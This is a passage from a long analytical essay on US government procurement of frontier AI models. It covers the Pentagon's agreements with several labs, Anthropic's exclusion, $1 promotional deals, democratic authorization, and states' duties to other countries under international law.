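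Anthropic nevertheless claims that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in business. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* points out that this is the company's own estimate and that no court has awarded it damages. In its offering documents, Anthropic says more cautiously that it "may experience material revenue losses", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

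Fast growth doesn't disprove the claim, because a company can lose $3 billion of sales and still more than double its revenue. But the Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million, so most of a loss that size would have to be business that Anthropic expected from elsewhere, such as military contractors that gave up Claude to protect their own Pentagon work. The government's power to frighten off other customers may therefore have mattered more to Anthropic than the government's own payments.

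The episode is a poor experiment because the exclusion was gradual and partial, and because Anthropic gained many smaller government customers while losing its most important one. In mid-June, the Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, according to Fortune (2026), so up to a third remained more than three months after the order. Civilian agencies came back after Judge Lin's preliminary ruling in March. Anthropic says that the number of people using Claude for Government each week has grown about eightfold since February.

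Demand for AI was also rising very quickly for other reasons. Businesses that already used Claude were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, and nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have grown without the dispute. The publicity may have helped, if some customers admired the company for refusing the Pentagon.

A shortage of computing power is another confounding factor. Customers wanted more of Claude than Anthropic could easily supply, and it had to rent extra capacity. If businesses were waiting for that capacity, losing the Pentagon freed some chips to serve them, and Anthropic lost little revenue overall. The same reasoning suggests that winning a government contract adds less to a busy lab's revenue than the contract is worth.

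Anthropic's growth did slow in the third quarter, and it went back to making an operating loss (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). thezvi blames models that customers disliked and stronger competition from OpenAI, though the slowdown could also be read as a delayed effect of the exclusion. In June, the Commerce Department's export controls had also led Anthropic to switch off two of its best models for every customer until the government lifted the controls. The government may have affected Anthropic's sales more as a regulator than as a buyer.

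Despite these problems, the episode is good evidence that a leading lab can thrive without the Pentagon. So by Lepora and Goodin's test, the Pentagon's money was not essential to Anthropic's part in the race. The money might still make a difference to a smaller lab. And the Pentagon took its business to other labs when it dropped Anthropic, so the exclusion can't show what would happen to the race if the government bought from none of them.

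### What a lab gets for a dollar

Under the near-free deals, the labs subsidized the government rather than the reverse, because they paid to run the models. In 2025, for example, OpenAI was subsidizing taxpayers when the Department of Education used ChatGPT.

The subsidy appears to have been large. GSA claims that OneGov has saved more than $1.8 billion, about $1.6 billion of it from AI deals (ExecutiveGov, 2026). If those figures are right, the labs have given the government twice as much as the four Pentagon agreements could pay them.

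The real subsidy is probably much smaller. Suppose a department gets 100,000 ChatGPT accounts for $1. At OpenAI's standard government fee of $15 per account per month, they would have cost $18 million a year, and an official might report nearly all of that as a saving. But if the department would have bought only 5,000 accounts at full price, it saves $900,000 a year, and OpenAI gives up the same amount in sales. Even so, no lab would have made these offers unless it expected something in return.

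One thing Anthropic gets is many new users. People who learn to draft letters with Claude get used to how it works, and their departments build training courses and software around it. Anthropic says that usage in federal civilian agencies has grown about twentyfold in a year. On September 30, 2026, a month before the $1 offer ended, it made its government product generally available with FedRAMP High authorization, a federal security approval for sensitive but unclassified work. Many agencies were therefore using Claude, and had permission to use it for more of their work, shortly before the price was due to rise.

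FedScoop writes that agencies had to "contend with dependency on promotional pricing" as the first offers ran out. If an agency has spent a year building its work around a $1 product, refusing the new price means retraining its staff and rebuilding its software. The lab can use this dependency to recover what it gave away. For example, a lab might spend $600,000 running its model for a department during the year it charges $1. If the department then pays $1.2 million a year and costs the lab $800,000 a year to serve, the lab recovers the $600,000 in 18 months, which is shorter than the 27-month term of OpenAI's new agreement.

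The switch to metered prices in the autumn of 2026 fits this account, and it also makes bills harder to predict. The research firm Gartner says sellers aren't open about how they calculate token use. Tracy Woo of Forrester, another research firm, warned that a few heavy users can run up a large part of the cost. An agency that encouraged everyone to experiment while the product was nearly free might find that this created its most expensive users.

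Private companies seem to have become similarly dependent. In a Zapier survey of 500 American executives, cited by ITPro, 47% said their firm would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off its service the next day. Executives may exaggerate, and Zapier has an interest in the result because it sells automation software that connects different products.

A lab can exploit this dependence only so far. The new agreements have no minimum purchase, and an agency that finds Claude or ChatGPT too expensive can turn to another lab, which limits what each lab can charge. Dependence makes switching harder but not impossible. The Pentagon replaced Claude for most of its classified work within seven months, although the change was disruptive.

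Anthropic's government deals do not seem to give it access to officials' conversations as training data. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026) notes that the company's terms for training on users' chats exclude government customers.

The charge of complicity therefore changes over the life of a deal. During the promotional year, citizens contribute almost no money, but their government gives the lab users and an established place in its work. After the switch to metered prices, citizens pay as any business customer does, partly because their government came to depend on the lab during the promotional year. An official who accepted the $1 offer without asking what would happen next made that outcome more likely, but ordinary taxpayers had nothing to do with the timing.

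### Vouching for a seller

A purchase can also help a company by improving its reputation. If a bank fits a certain lock on its vault, a jeweler may buy the same lock without testing it because she assumes the bank did. Economists call this certification. Certification could matter a great deal to a lab that raises money from investors. Anthropic's stock-market listing on November 19, 2026 raised $81.3 billion. If its government business had made investors willing to pay 1% more, that would have been worth about $813 million, four times the ceiling on the Pentagon agreement.

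Anthropic evidently wants investors to know about its government customers. According to Freedom Bunker, the founders' letter in the offering documents says the company works with the federal government, many states and American allies, in areas from child services to "intelligence collection".

Some of the best evidence on certification concerns much smaller firms. In *The Government as Venture Capitalist* (1999), the economist Josh Lerner studied the Small Business Innovation Research program, through which federal agencies pay small companies to develop new technology. He compared firms that had won awards with similar firms that had not. Over a decade, the winners grew faster and were more likely to attract venture capital, but only in places where many venture capitalists already worked. Firms that won more money did no better than those that won less.

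That last result is hard to explain if the money itself helped, because more money should have helped more. It makes sense if the award worked like a certificate, because a firm would gain nothing from having more than one. Lerner concluded that awards had helped investors identify young firms worth considering, although he also thought political pressure had distorted some of the award decisions.

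Sabrina Howell reached a different conclusion in *Financing Innovation* (2017), using better data on one part of the program. The Department of Energy had ranked its applicants, so she could compare firms that narrowly won a grant with similar firms that narrowly missed one. A first grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a firm's chance of later getting venture capital, from 10% to 19%. The effect was strongest for firms that were short of cash. Howell argued that the grants worked because they paid for prototypes, which showed investors that the technology was promising, and that the government's approval had little effect.

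Howell's method is more convincing, because Lerner's winners may have been better firms from the start. But neither explanation fits the frontier labs well. A certificate is most useful to an unknown company, and by July 2025 investors knew a great deal about OpenAI. Howell's explanation applies to firms that can't afford their own prototypes, and a company with billions in the bank can. The Pentagon could offer access that private investors could not, such as briefings on missions and datasets for testing a model on military tasks.

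Certification may have mattered more for xAI, because Grok's outburst came only days before the award. Another agency that saw the award might have assumed that Pentagon experts had tested the model and found it acceptable, but the department had postponed much of the assessment to the prototyping stage. When a buyer hasn't checked a product, the purchase misleads anyone who relies on it as a sign of quality.

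Anthropic's exclusion also tests this, since the government publicly labeled the company a security risk. Anthropic warned in its offering documents that government attitudes could damage its relationships with commercial customers. Investors do not seem to have been very worried. Two days before the listing, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share, and the shares sold for $83. The price might have been higher without the label. Investors may also have seen the label as punishment for a political quarrel, in which case they would have learned little from it about the quality of Claude.

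### Endorsing a lab or endorsing the race

Certification depends on whether other people change their minds. In *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the legal scholar Richard Pildes argue that public acts also express attitudes, such as respect or contempt, and that we can judge a government partly by the attitudes its acts express. An act's meaning depends on how it fits with a society's practices and shared understandings, not only on what officials privately intended. A mayor who holds a reception for veterans and makes the Black veterans use the back door insults them, even if he sincerely says he was only trying to avoid a crowd.

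Most purchases express very little. When the government buys a mill's paper, for example, nobody takes it as a sign that the government admires the mill. A purchase means more when officials give reasons for it that go beyond the product, or when they reject other sellers for what those sellers stand for.

The AI deals are hard to see as an endorsement of any one lab, since the Pentagon gave four rivals the same ceiling and GSA lists competing products side by side. But a government can be neutral among the members of a group and still favor the group. American courts have faced a similar issue in deciding whether public displays endorse religion. In 1989, the Supreme Court rejected a nativity scene that stood alone in a Pittsburgh courthouse but allowed a menorah beside a Christmas tree outside another public building. Justice Anthony Kennedy and others criticized this endorsement test,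 and the court has since abandoned it, but it captures a real difference. A city hall that displayed the symbols of every faith would not be promoting any one of them, though an atheist might reasonably think it was promoting religion.

By the same reasoning, a government that offers a deal to every major lab could be endorsing the race among them. Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI, according to thezvi's reading of the offering documents.

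A defender of the deals could reply that the library's newspapers also share features the library doesn't endorse, such as printing horoscopes. Buying from racing companies endorses racing only if racing is part of what the buyer values in them. This reply works fairly well for GSA, which offers agencies office software at a discount. An agency that buys Gemini to summarize reports need not care whether Google is ahead of OpenAI. The reply works much less well for the Pentagon, because Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum made quick access to the newest models a main criterion for buying. Purchases under that memorandum express approval of the race, or at least of the speed that makes it dangerous.

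The government excluded Anthropic after the company refused a contract term, but kept xAI despite its own staff's warnings about Grok. People could reasonably conclude that the government cares more about whether a lab accepts its terms than about whether the lab is safe. If it had instead excluded a lab for skipping safety tests, buying from the others would have suggested that safety mattered to it.

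An endorsement of this kind may be wrong without making anyone complicit, since complicity requires a contribution. If the labs would race just as hard without official approval, the approval contributes nothing to the race. A citizen could still object to it, just as she could if her town put up a statue honoring a dead tyrant.

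## Whether voters authorized the deals

Hegseth has said that military decisions belong to the commander-in-chief and the American people, not to technology executives. But Americans never voted on the AI deals, and very few have read any of the contracts. Whether the government still acted with their authority depends on how directly citizens must approve a purchase for it to count as made on their behalf.

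### Three grades of authorization

Suppose a woman who is going abroad for a year asks her brother to manage her money. Her request gives him some authority for anything sensible he does with it. He has more if she signed a form that lets him buy shares, and more still if she read about a particular company and told him to go ahead. A government purchase can have similar grades of authorization:

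- Electoral authorization: citizens elected the government that made the purchase.
- Legislative authorization: their representatives passed a law or budget that covers it.
- Informed acceptance: the public knew roughly what the government was buying, and on what terms, and accepted it.

The theories of citizens' responsibility differ in how much they require. The verdicts in the table are inferences from their premises.

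| Theory | What it requires | Do the AI deals meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stilz (repair) | An elected government that protects basic rights and acts within the law | Probably |
| Pasternak (repair) | No vote on the deal, but citizens who willingly take part in the state and could accept such a deal as part of its work | Probably, unless the redactions hide something extreme |
| Beerbohm (blame) | A vote, or a failure to act, by someone who knew or should have known | Barely for votes in 2024, more clearly for what people did later |
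| Kutz (blame) | Something close to informed acceptance, since a participant has to know what she is helping to do | Only for people who followed the news |
| Lawford-Smith (blame) | Citizens who closely control what officials decide | No |

Stilz and Pasternak ask citizens only to help with repair, and an election and a lawful purchase may be enough to justify that. Blaming a citizen requires more, because blame depends on what the citizen knew or should have known.

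The Pentagon agreements have little electoral authorization. The Pentagon announced them only after the 2024 election, so a voter who opposed them had no obvious way to vote against them. But most government purchases, such as boots for soldiers, have no more electoral authorization than this, and few people would say that the Pentagon lacks the authority to make them.

### The legal path of a Pentagon agreement

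Section 4022 of title 10, U.S. Code, lets the Pentagon use "other transaction" agreements to develop prototypes. These are not ordinary contracts, so they aren't subject to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook. The law requires competition only "to the maximum extent practicable". If officials chose the company competitively and its prototype succeeds, they can give it a production contract without another competition.

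Ethics rules for procurement still apply, and an agreement has to meet one of four conditions, such as giving a significant role to a company that doesn't usually do defense work. The head of Congress's audit office can usually examine the records if the agreement provides for more than $5 million in payments. But a company is exempt if it signed no other deal with audit rights in the previous year, and an official can waive the requirement after telling Congress why.

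The approval needed depends on how much the Pentagon expects to pay:

| Expected cost, including all options | Who must approve in writing | When Congress must hear of it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $100 million | Nobody beyond the usual signatory | No notice required |
| Over $100 million, up to $500 million | The head of the contracting activity, who must find the method essential to the prototype's success | No notice required |
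| Over $500 million | The agency's senior procurement executive, who must find it essential to critical national security objectives | At least 30 days beforehand |
| Production after a prototype, over $100 million | A senior official, such as an under secretary | When the official uses the authority |

The Pentagon must notify Congress in advance when an agreement reaches $500 million. That threshold applies to each agreement separately, and each of these four has a ceiling of $200 million. The Pentagon did not necessarily split the money to avoid the requirement, since separate agreements are the normal way to buy from four rivals. Still, it could commit up to $800 million to one program without having to tell any committee first.

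The lower threshold for production may not fill the gap. OpenAI moved onto classified networks through an amendment to its prototype agreement, according to The Intercept, and if that work still counts as a prototype, the production rule doesn't apply to it. If the Pentagon does move to production, one of the officials who can approve the contract is Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who led the talks with Anthropic.

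Congress chose this system, and in 2017 it even told the defense secretary to establish a preference for these agreements in prototype work. It has also required reports listing the participants, payments and purposes of the previous year's agreements, but those reports arrive too late to stop a deal.

Congress also approves the money, but in very large amounts. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts the president's request for 2027 at $1.07 trillion, and one lab's ceiling is less than two cents in every $100 of that. In fiscal 2025, when the Pentagon signed the agreements, the armed forces ran for a whole year on a continuing resolution, which mostly extends earlier funding. The committee notes that this had never happened before. The agreements therefore have legislative authorization, but only in the way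 that the brother's form covers shares in general. Congress approved a type of agreement and a total budget, but not these four companies or their terms.

### What vote a $1 deal needs

A $1 OneGov deal needs no separate vote, because an agency can pay the dollar out of money it already has. When the first offers appeared, federal rules also let agencies make purchases under $10,000 without seeking competing bids.

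This exposes a weakness in the rules, which judge a purchase's importance by its price. Price works for trucks because a department that buys ten times as many spends roughly ten times as much. But the near-free deals put AI tools within reach of millions of people for less than the price of a used car. A lab that cuts its price to $1 also frees the buyer from most outside checks, whether or not it intends to.

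The move to metered prices partly corrects this, because an agency that runs up a $50 million bill for Claude may have to justify it to the committees that set its budget. But Congress gets its best chance to object only after employees have come to depend on the product.

Congress could still stop a cheap deal by passing a law. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, note that the defense act for fiscal 2026 banned certain foreign AI products, including those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Congress left the American labs' products alone, but that is good evidence of acceptance only if it knew what the Pentagon had agreed with the labs, and much of that was secret.

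### What the public could find out

Almost everything citizens know about the contracts' terms, beyond what the Pentagon announced, comes from a freedom-of-information suit that The Intercept brought with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Redacted documents from the suit came out more than a year after the labs signed.

The suit also led to a dispute about the status of the document that called for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. Another document, signed by both sides on February 6, 2026, indicated that OpenAI had agreed that day to a version of the contract with the same number.

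A Justice Department lawyer confirmed to The Intercept that the document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard that confirmation. A Pentagon official suggested that the document might be a draft and promised a full explanation, then stopped replying. Days after that, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date. OpenAI says it rejected the phrase and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it.

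OpenAI's account is plausible, because a company that lied about a signed contract would risk exposure in the same lawsuit. But citizens had little evidence to check it against. The February 27 version has the same section heading, but the government had blacked out everything beneath it. If the government's own lawyer couldn't say for several days which contract was in force, voters can't reasonably be expected to have known.

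Spending is also hard to follow. Poulson explains in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency* that other transaction agreements are exempt from disclosure on USAspending.gov because they fall outside ordinary contracting rules. The public therefore can't infer how much the Pentagon has paid from the absence of the labs' agreements on that site. Another federal database lists such agreements, but since February 2026 its website has redirected visitors to one that requires a login.

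Poulson found that OpenAI had a $3.5 million contract to train staff at US Cyber Command, which almost nobody had reported. The Pentagon had by then committed only $2 million under its much better-known $200 million agreement with OpenAI. Poulson also found two fake subawards to OpenAI in the official data, which a security researcher had planted to show that fake entries could be added.

### How much voters need to know

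Thomas Hobbes thought that once people have authorized a ruler, everything the ruler does counts as theirs. Hanna Pitkin, in *The Concept of Representation* (1967), objected that this puts no limits on what people have authorized. She thought representatives must act in people's interests and be responsive to them. They may go against people's wishes, but they then owe a good explanation. The Pentagon has explained why it wants frontier AI, but not why it needs any particular term it has blacked out of the contracts. By Pitkin's standard, it therefore represents the public better in running the program than in setting the terms.

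The philosopher Philip Pettit cares less about whether citizens approved a decision than about whether they can challenge it. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that challenging a decision requires reasons open to scrutiny, a channel for complaints and a forum that will hear them fairly. Anthropic had all three, since it could see the government's stated reasons and sue. But an ordinary citizen can't dispute a clause she has never seen, and federal courts generally won't hear a taxpayer whose only complaint is how the government spends money.

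Cristina Lafont, in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), opposes arrangements that expect citizens to defer blindly to other people's decisions. She doesn't oppose delegation itself. A patient defers to her surgeon, but not blindly if she can look up his record and ask another doctor. The redacted contracts give citizens no such check. The Pentagon could meet Lafont's standard without publishing everything if it showed the full text to members of Congress who are able to object. But it is hard to see how hiding the whole "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's contract protects soldiers the way hiding a list of targets would.

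The legal scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argue in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that agencies often buy machine-learning systems as if they were office equipment, although the design of these systems settles policy questions. An agency that wrote the same policy as a regulation would normally have to publish a draft, take comments and give reasons. How often a military model refuses an order is one policy question that officials can settle in a product description.

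Their remedy suits civilian agencies better than the Pentagon, because federal law exempts military matters from the usual process for making regulations. GSA's retreat on its draft AI clause shows that inviting comments can change a policy. But the objections that persuaded GSA came from companies, so a comment period doesn't guarantee that anyone will speak for the public.

### Delegating now and punishing later

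A defender of the deals could say that it is too much to require voters' informed acceptance, which nobody demands for a radar contract. The government makes thousands of purchases a day, and the public would have no time for anything else if it had to study each one. Voters elect politicians to do that work and can remove them if they buy badly.

This reply is convincing for most purchases, including most of the civilian AI deals. If an agency picks a poor chatbot, people will find out and the agency can switch to another. But the reply works only if voters learn what went wrong while they can still do something about it, and an election after a catastrophe would be too late. They also need someone to punish, and since President Trump can't run for a third term, they can punish only his party.

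Voters had their first chance to authorize the deals in the national election of November 3, 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI. They cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice, but they don't give the question's wording or the sample size. A voter angry about a data center's effect on her electricity bill could have given that answer, as could one who objected to the Pentagon agreements, so the poll is better evidence that people care about AI than of what they think about the government buying it.

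An earlier poll addressed speed more directly. In April and May 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, surveyed 3,128 American adults. They asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. About 80% preferred the rules and 9% preferred speed.

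That is far from Hegseth's view that "speed wins", but the question did not mention a rival, and people might have answered differently if told that China would get ahead. The question was also about rules rather than purchases, and someone could want strict rules and still want the army to have Claude. The poll suggests that when the Pentagon signed the agreements, the public hadn't accepted a policy of putting speed first, but it doesn't show that the public rejected the agreements.

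Even a poll about the contracts could not show informed acceptance if respondents had never heard of them. A better test would be to brief a few hundred randomly chosen citizens on the terms and let them question both sides before giving their opinion. Lafont would not let such a panel decide for everyone else, but she thinks it can usefully warn the public that a policy might not survive closer scrutiny.

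### What Congress did in the defense bill

Congress can demand the contracts and change the law, which most voters can't do. Its main opportunity is the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defense policy every year. The House passed its bill for fiscal 2027 on July 22, 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) gives the vote as 216–212, while MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* gives it as 219–206. The Senate had failed to open debate on its own bill a week earlier, so staff from both chambers negotiated a compromise. In early December, Congress expected to release the final text within days, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

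The Senate committee's bill responds most directly to the dispute with Anthropic. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that commanders would have to keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, and that operators would need a way to stop an autonomous weapon. AI could never decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban using AI to monitor or profile people in the United States, though Liang thinks it is less specific about surveillance than some rival proposals. If these terms became law, elected lawmakers would set the limits, as Hegseth says they should, and the limits would resemble the ones for which he excluded Anthropic.

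The House bill leaves more to the Pentagon. It would create a department-wide program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and a framework for adopting new models faster, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

Most of these provisions concern what the military does with AI. The reporting program would cover development and testing, but only within the department, so it would probably miss an accident in a lab's own tests. None of them would require a lab to test its next model for longer or pause after a bad result. Congress would authorize the military's use of AI much more clearly by passing such a bill, but it would not have considered whether the purchases help drive the race.

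The act for fiscal 2026 came closer to that question. It required the Pentagon to set up a committee of senior officials on advanced AI, including systems that might match human abilities in general, and to report to Congress on the risks by January 31, 2027. The deadline for creating the committee was April 1, but as of June 30, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that it existed. The act also requires a standard way of assessing AI models, but the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. A two-year agreement signed in July 2025 would have ended six months before then.

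The new Democratic majorities take over on January 3, 2027. Adam Smith, who is in line to lead the House Armed Services Committee, has promised more public testimony from officials and a close look at contracts with private companies, according to Greenberg Traurig. He may meet resistance, because President Trump has told federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their government work and to work with it on the response, according to Defense Daily's *AI-Focused Defense Firms Increase Lobbying Expenditures by More Than 60 Percent*.

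If Smith's committee obtained the full agreements and published what it safely could, Americans could for the first time accept or reject the deals knowing their terms, and would find it harder to claim ignorance.

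## What the buying state owes other countries

Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. If the AI race ended in a global catastrophe, most of the dead would be people who had never voted in an American election or paid American taxes. They could not be complicit in the US government's contracts with AI labs, but they might have a claim against the United States for signing them.

A government may favor its own people when it hands out benefits, so the United States does not wrong Kenyans by building a hospital in Ohio. But a government has much less freedom to endanger foreigners for its own people's sake. A father whose children are late for school has no right to speed down a street where other children are playing.

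### Responsibility for results

In *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), David Miller distinguishes remedial responsibility, the duty to help stop or repair a harm, from outcome responsibility. A person has outcome responsibility for a result if it came from her own choices and a reasonable person could have foreseen it, whether or not she did anything wrong. A man whose bonfire scorches his neighbor's fence should replace the fence even if he took ordinary care.

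Miller thinks whole nations can have outcome responsibility. One of his models is a worker-owned factory that pollutes because most of the workers voted against a cleaner process. Those who lost the vote still share the cost of cleaning up, because they had a fair chance to win and they share the profits. Steinhoff (2014), in *A Critique of David Miller's Like Minded Group and Cooperative Practice Models*, argues that this model fails for groups of any kind, not only for nations. Foreigners' claims are against the American state, which signed the contracts and can pay its own debts, so they don't depend on whether Miller or Steinhoff is right.

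Dzah's thesis on Miller's book lists six reasons a state might owe a remedy. Miller weighs them together. The last column applies them to the AI race.

| Ground | What it asks | Does it apply to the United States? |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Did the state help to cause the harm? | Perhaps slightly, since the contracts are small beside the labs' revenue |
| Moral responsibility | Was the state at fault? | Only if it was wrong to buy, or to buy on these terms |
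| Outcome responsibility | Did the harm foreseeably follow from its choices? | In part, though the labs made most of the choices |
| Benefit | Did the state gain from what caused the harm? | Yes, it uses the models |
| Capacity | Can the state put things right? | More than any other, because it has legal authority over the leading American labs |
| Community | Does the state have special ties to the victims? | Yes with its allies, less so with strangers |

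Capacity is the hardest of these to deny. Brooks points out in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations* that, on Miller's view, a nation can owe help with a problem it neither caused nor was at fault for. The United States could therefore owe other countries an effort to make the race safer even if its purchases had not sped it up. But that duty would come from its power over the labs, so it would exist even if no agency had ever bought a chatbot. Brooks also questions Miller's belief that only nations should carry out such duties. A lab with more than $100 billion in the bank could carry out some of them too.

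### A say for everyone affected

People abroad might also complain that nobody asked them. Fung and Gray state the all-affected principle as the idea that everyone whom a decision affects should be able to influence it. In 2007, Goodin, in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, gave the best-known argument for it:

1. A democracy cannot settle by vote who its voters are, because it would first need to know who could take part in that vote.
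2. It therefore needs a principle for choosing them. Shared territory or history usually seems a good basis because people who live together affect one another's interests.
3. If interests are what matter, everyone whose interests are at stake should have a vote, wherever they live.
4. Nobody can tell in advance whom a decision will affect, since that depends on what the voters choose. The vote should therefore go to everyone whom any possible decision could affect.

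The obvious objection is that almost everyone in the world would then have a vote on almost everything, so a Peruvian could vote on bus fares in Cleveland. Critics add that a principle that includes everybody cannot show where one electorate ends and another begins, which was its purpose.

Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, accepts half of this. He thinks that an ideal world would have no limit on who votes, but that there should still be limits on what they vote about. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, discuss giving people more voting weight on decisions that affect them more. They also consider a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca. Everyone would get the same total voting power and could spread it across decisions as they liked, so the Peruvian would probably use none of hers on bus fares.

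Weighting votes by how much each person has at stake would leave most civilian AI contracts to Americans, because it makes almost no difference to a farmer in Kenya whether the Department of Education uses Gemini or ChatGPT. But if paying labs to build more powerful models puts everyone's life at risk, the farmer has as much at stake as a voter in Ohio, and Americans would have about 4% of the votes. People disagree about whether it does, so somebody would have to settle the main dispute before anyone could count the votes.

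It's unclear how people abroad would vote on the Pentagon agreements. Many in Taiwan or Poland depend on American military power and might vote for them. Goodin's principle supports giving people abroad a hearing, whatever they would say. Governments won't soon let foreigners vote on their defense budgets, but they could tell people abroad about serious dangers and listen to their objections before going ahead.

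### The no-harm rule

International law already imposes a similar duty for pollution. A state must not let activities on its territory cause significant harm in another state. The rule goes back to a case about a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged crops and trees across the border in Washington State. A private company owned the smelter, but in 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible and ordered limits on the fumes. Canada had agreed by treaty to accept the tribunal's decision, which made it easier to hold Canada responsible for a company's actions.

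In the *Pulp Mills* case (2010), Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorized two mills on the river between them. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, found no proof that the one working mill had polluted the river unlawfully. But it held that Uruguay had broken a treaty on the river by failing to inform Argentina properly before authorizing the mills. It also held that general international law requires a state to assess the environmental effects of an industrial project that may seriously harm a neighbor.

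The state owes other countries due diligence, which means it must take reasonable care but does not have to guarantee the result. A lifeguard who watches the water and swims out at once has done her duty even if the swimmer drowns. For a state, reasonable care includes making suitable rules and enforcing them against private companies. More dangerous activities require more care.

Under the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), a state should require its permission for a hazardous activity, assess the risk, notify the countries the activity might harm, and consult them about prevention. It should also warn them without delay in an emergency. The articles cover a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of lesser harm, so a danger from AI can count even if it is unlikely. Countries have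 not made the articles a treaty, but courts treat parts of them as a guide to existing law.

The articles apply only to harm that an activity causes "through its physical consequences", because the commission wanted to leave out economic policy. If a Federal Reserve rate increase leads a factory in Mexico to close, the United States has not broken the no-harm rule. An AI purchase is also an economic act, so a foreign government would have to base its complaint on what the lab did in training or testing its models. An engineered virus that escaped from a laboratory would clearly have physical consequences. If software shut down a foreign power grid, lawyers could argue about whether the physical link was direct enough. Copied files would probably fall outside the articles.

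An earlier draft from the International Law Commission also had a bracketed clause for activities that carry no such risk but "none the less cause such harm". The commission left it out of the final articles. The clause might have been useful for AI agents, which can do damage during a task that nobody thought was dangerous.

Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* applies the general duty to AI agents cautiously, saying that international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow companies to develop and deploy these agents on their territory. The duty would cover harm to companies and individuals abroad as well as to other states.

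The Pentagon agreements could make this duty more demanding for the United States. A government can be expected to guard only against harm it could foresee, and the four labs have promised to brief the Pentagon on the risks of their next models. After such a briefing, officials could hardly claim that they had not foreseen the danger. In June 2026, export controls led Anthropic to switch off two models, which showed that officials can also stop a lab from selling a product.

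### When a lab's acts count as the state's

A state that fails to control a company is responsible for its own failure, not for what the company did. To attribute the company's act to the state, a foreign government would have to show that the act meets one of the tests in another set of articles, on state responsibility, that the commission finished in 2001.

| When a company's act counts as the state's | Example | Do the AI deals meet the test? |
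|---|---|---|
| The law has given the company governmental powers, and it is using them | A security firm runs a state prison | No, because training a model is not a governmental power |
| The company acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | An agency pays a lab to break into a foreign network | Only if officials directed the particular operation |
| The state adopts the act as its own afterward | A government defends a company's break-in and keeps what it took | No public sign of this |

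If American soldiers use Claude to choose a target, the strike is the state's act no matter who wrote the software, because soldiers are part of the state.

Buying from a lab doesn't pass the second test, because a customer does not usually control its supplier. The ICJ set a high standard for control in Nicaragua v. United States (1986). The United States had financed, armed and trained the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government, but the court held that their abuses were not American acts because the United States had not controlled the operations in which they took place. A contract worth up to $200 million, or a $1 subscription, gives the government far less control over OpenAI than the United States had over the contras.

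But the court did hold the United States responsible for its own acts, and it found that funding the rebels was an unlawful intervention in Nicaragua's affairs. A payment can therefore break international law even if the payer isn't responsible for everything the recipient does, but only if the payment breaks a duty the state owes. The rule on complicity among states would not apply here, because it covers only help given to another state that does wrong, and the recipient here is a company.

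### The climate opinion

The ICJ's opinion on climate change of July 23, 2025 is the nearest precedent for treating public funding of a global danger as a wrong. According to ELAW's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2025), the judges wrote that a state's failure to protect the climate, including through "the provision of fossil fuel subsidies", may be an internationally wrongful act. A state that commits such an act must stop it, guarantee not to repeat it, and make full reparation to the countries it has injured.

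According to the American Society of International Law, the judges held that a state does wrong by breaking a duty, such as the duty to regulate private companies, and not by emitting greenhouse gases "per se". They accepted that the link between one state's conduct and the damage is "more tenuous" than with local pollution, but did not think this made the link impossible to prove. The opinion is advisory and does not find that any particular country has broken the law.

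Some of this reasoning fits AI well. In both cases, private companies create most of the danger, their governments help pay for it, and much of the harm would fall on people elsewhere. The judges also based states' duties partly on customary law, which applies to countries outside the climate treaties. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 July 2025* (2025) notes that this matters because the United States has withdrawn from the Paris Agreement. By similar reasoning, a country could not avoid a customary duty of care over AI just by refusing to sign an AI treaty.

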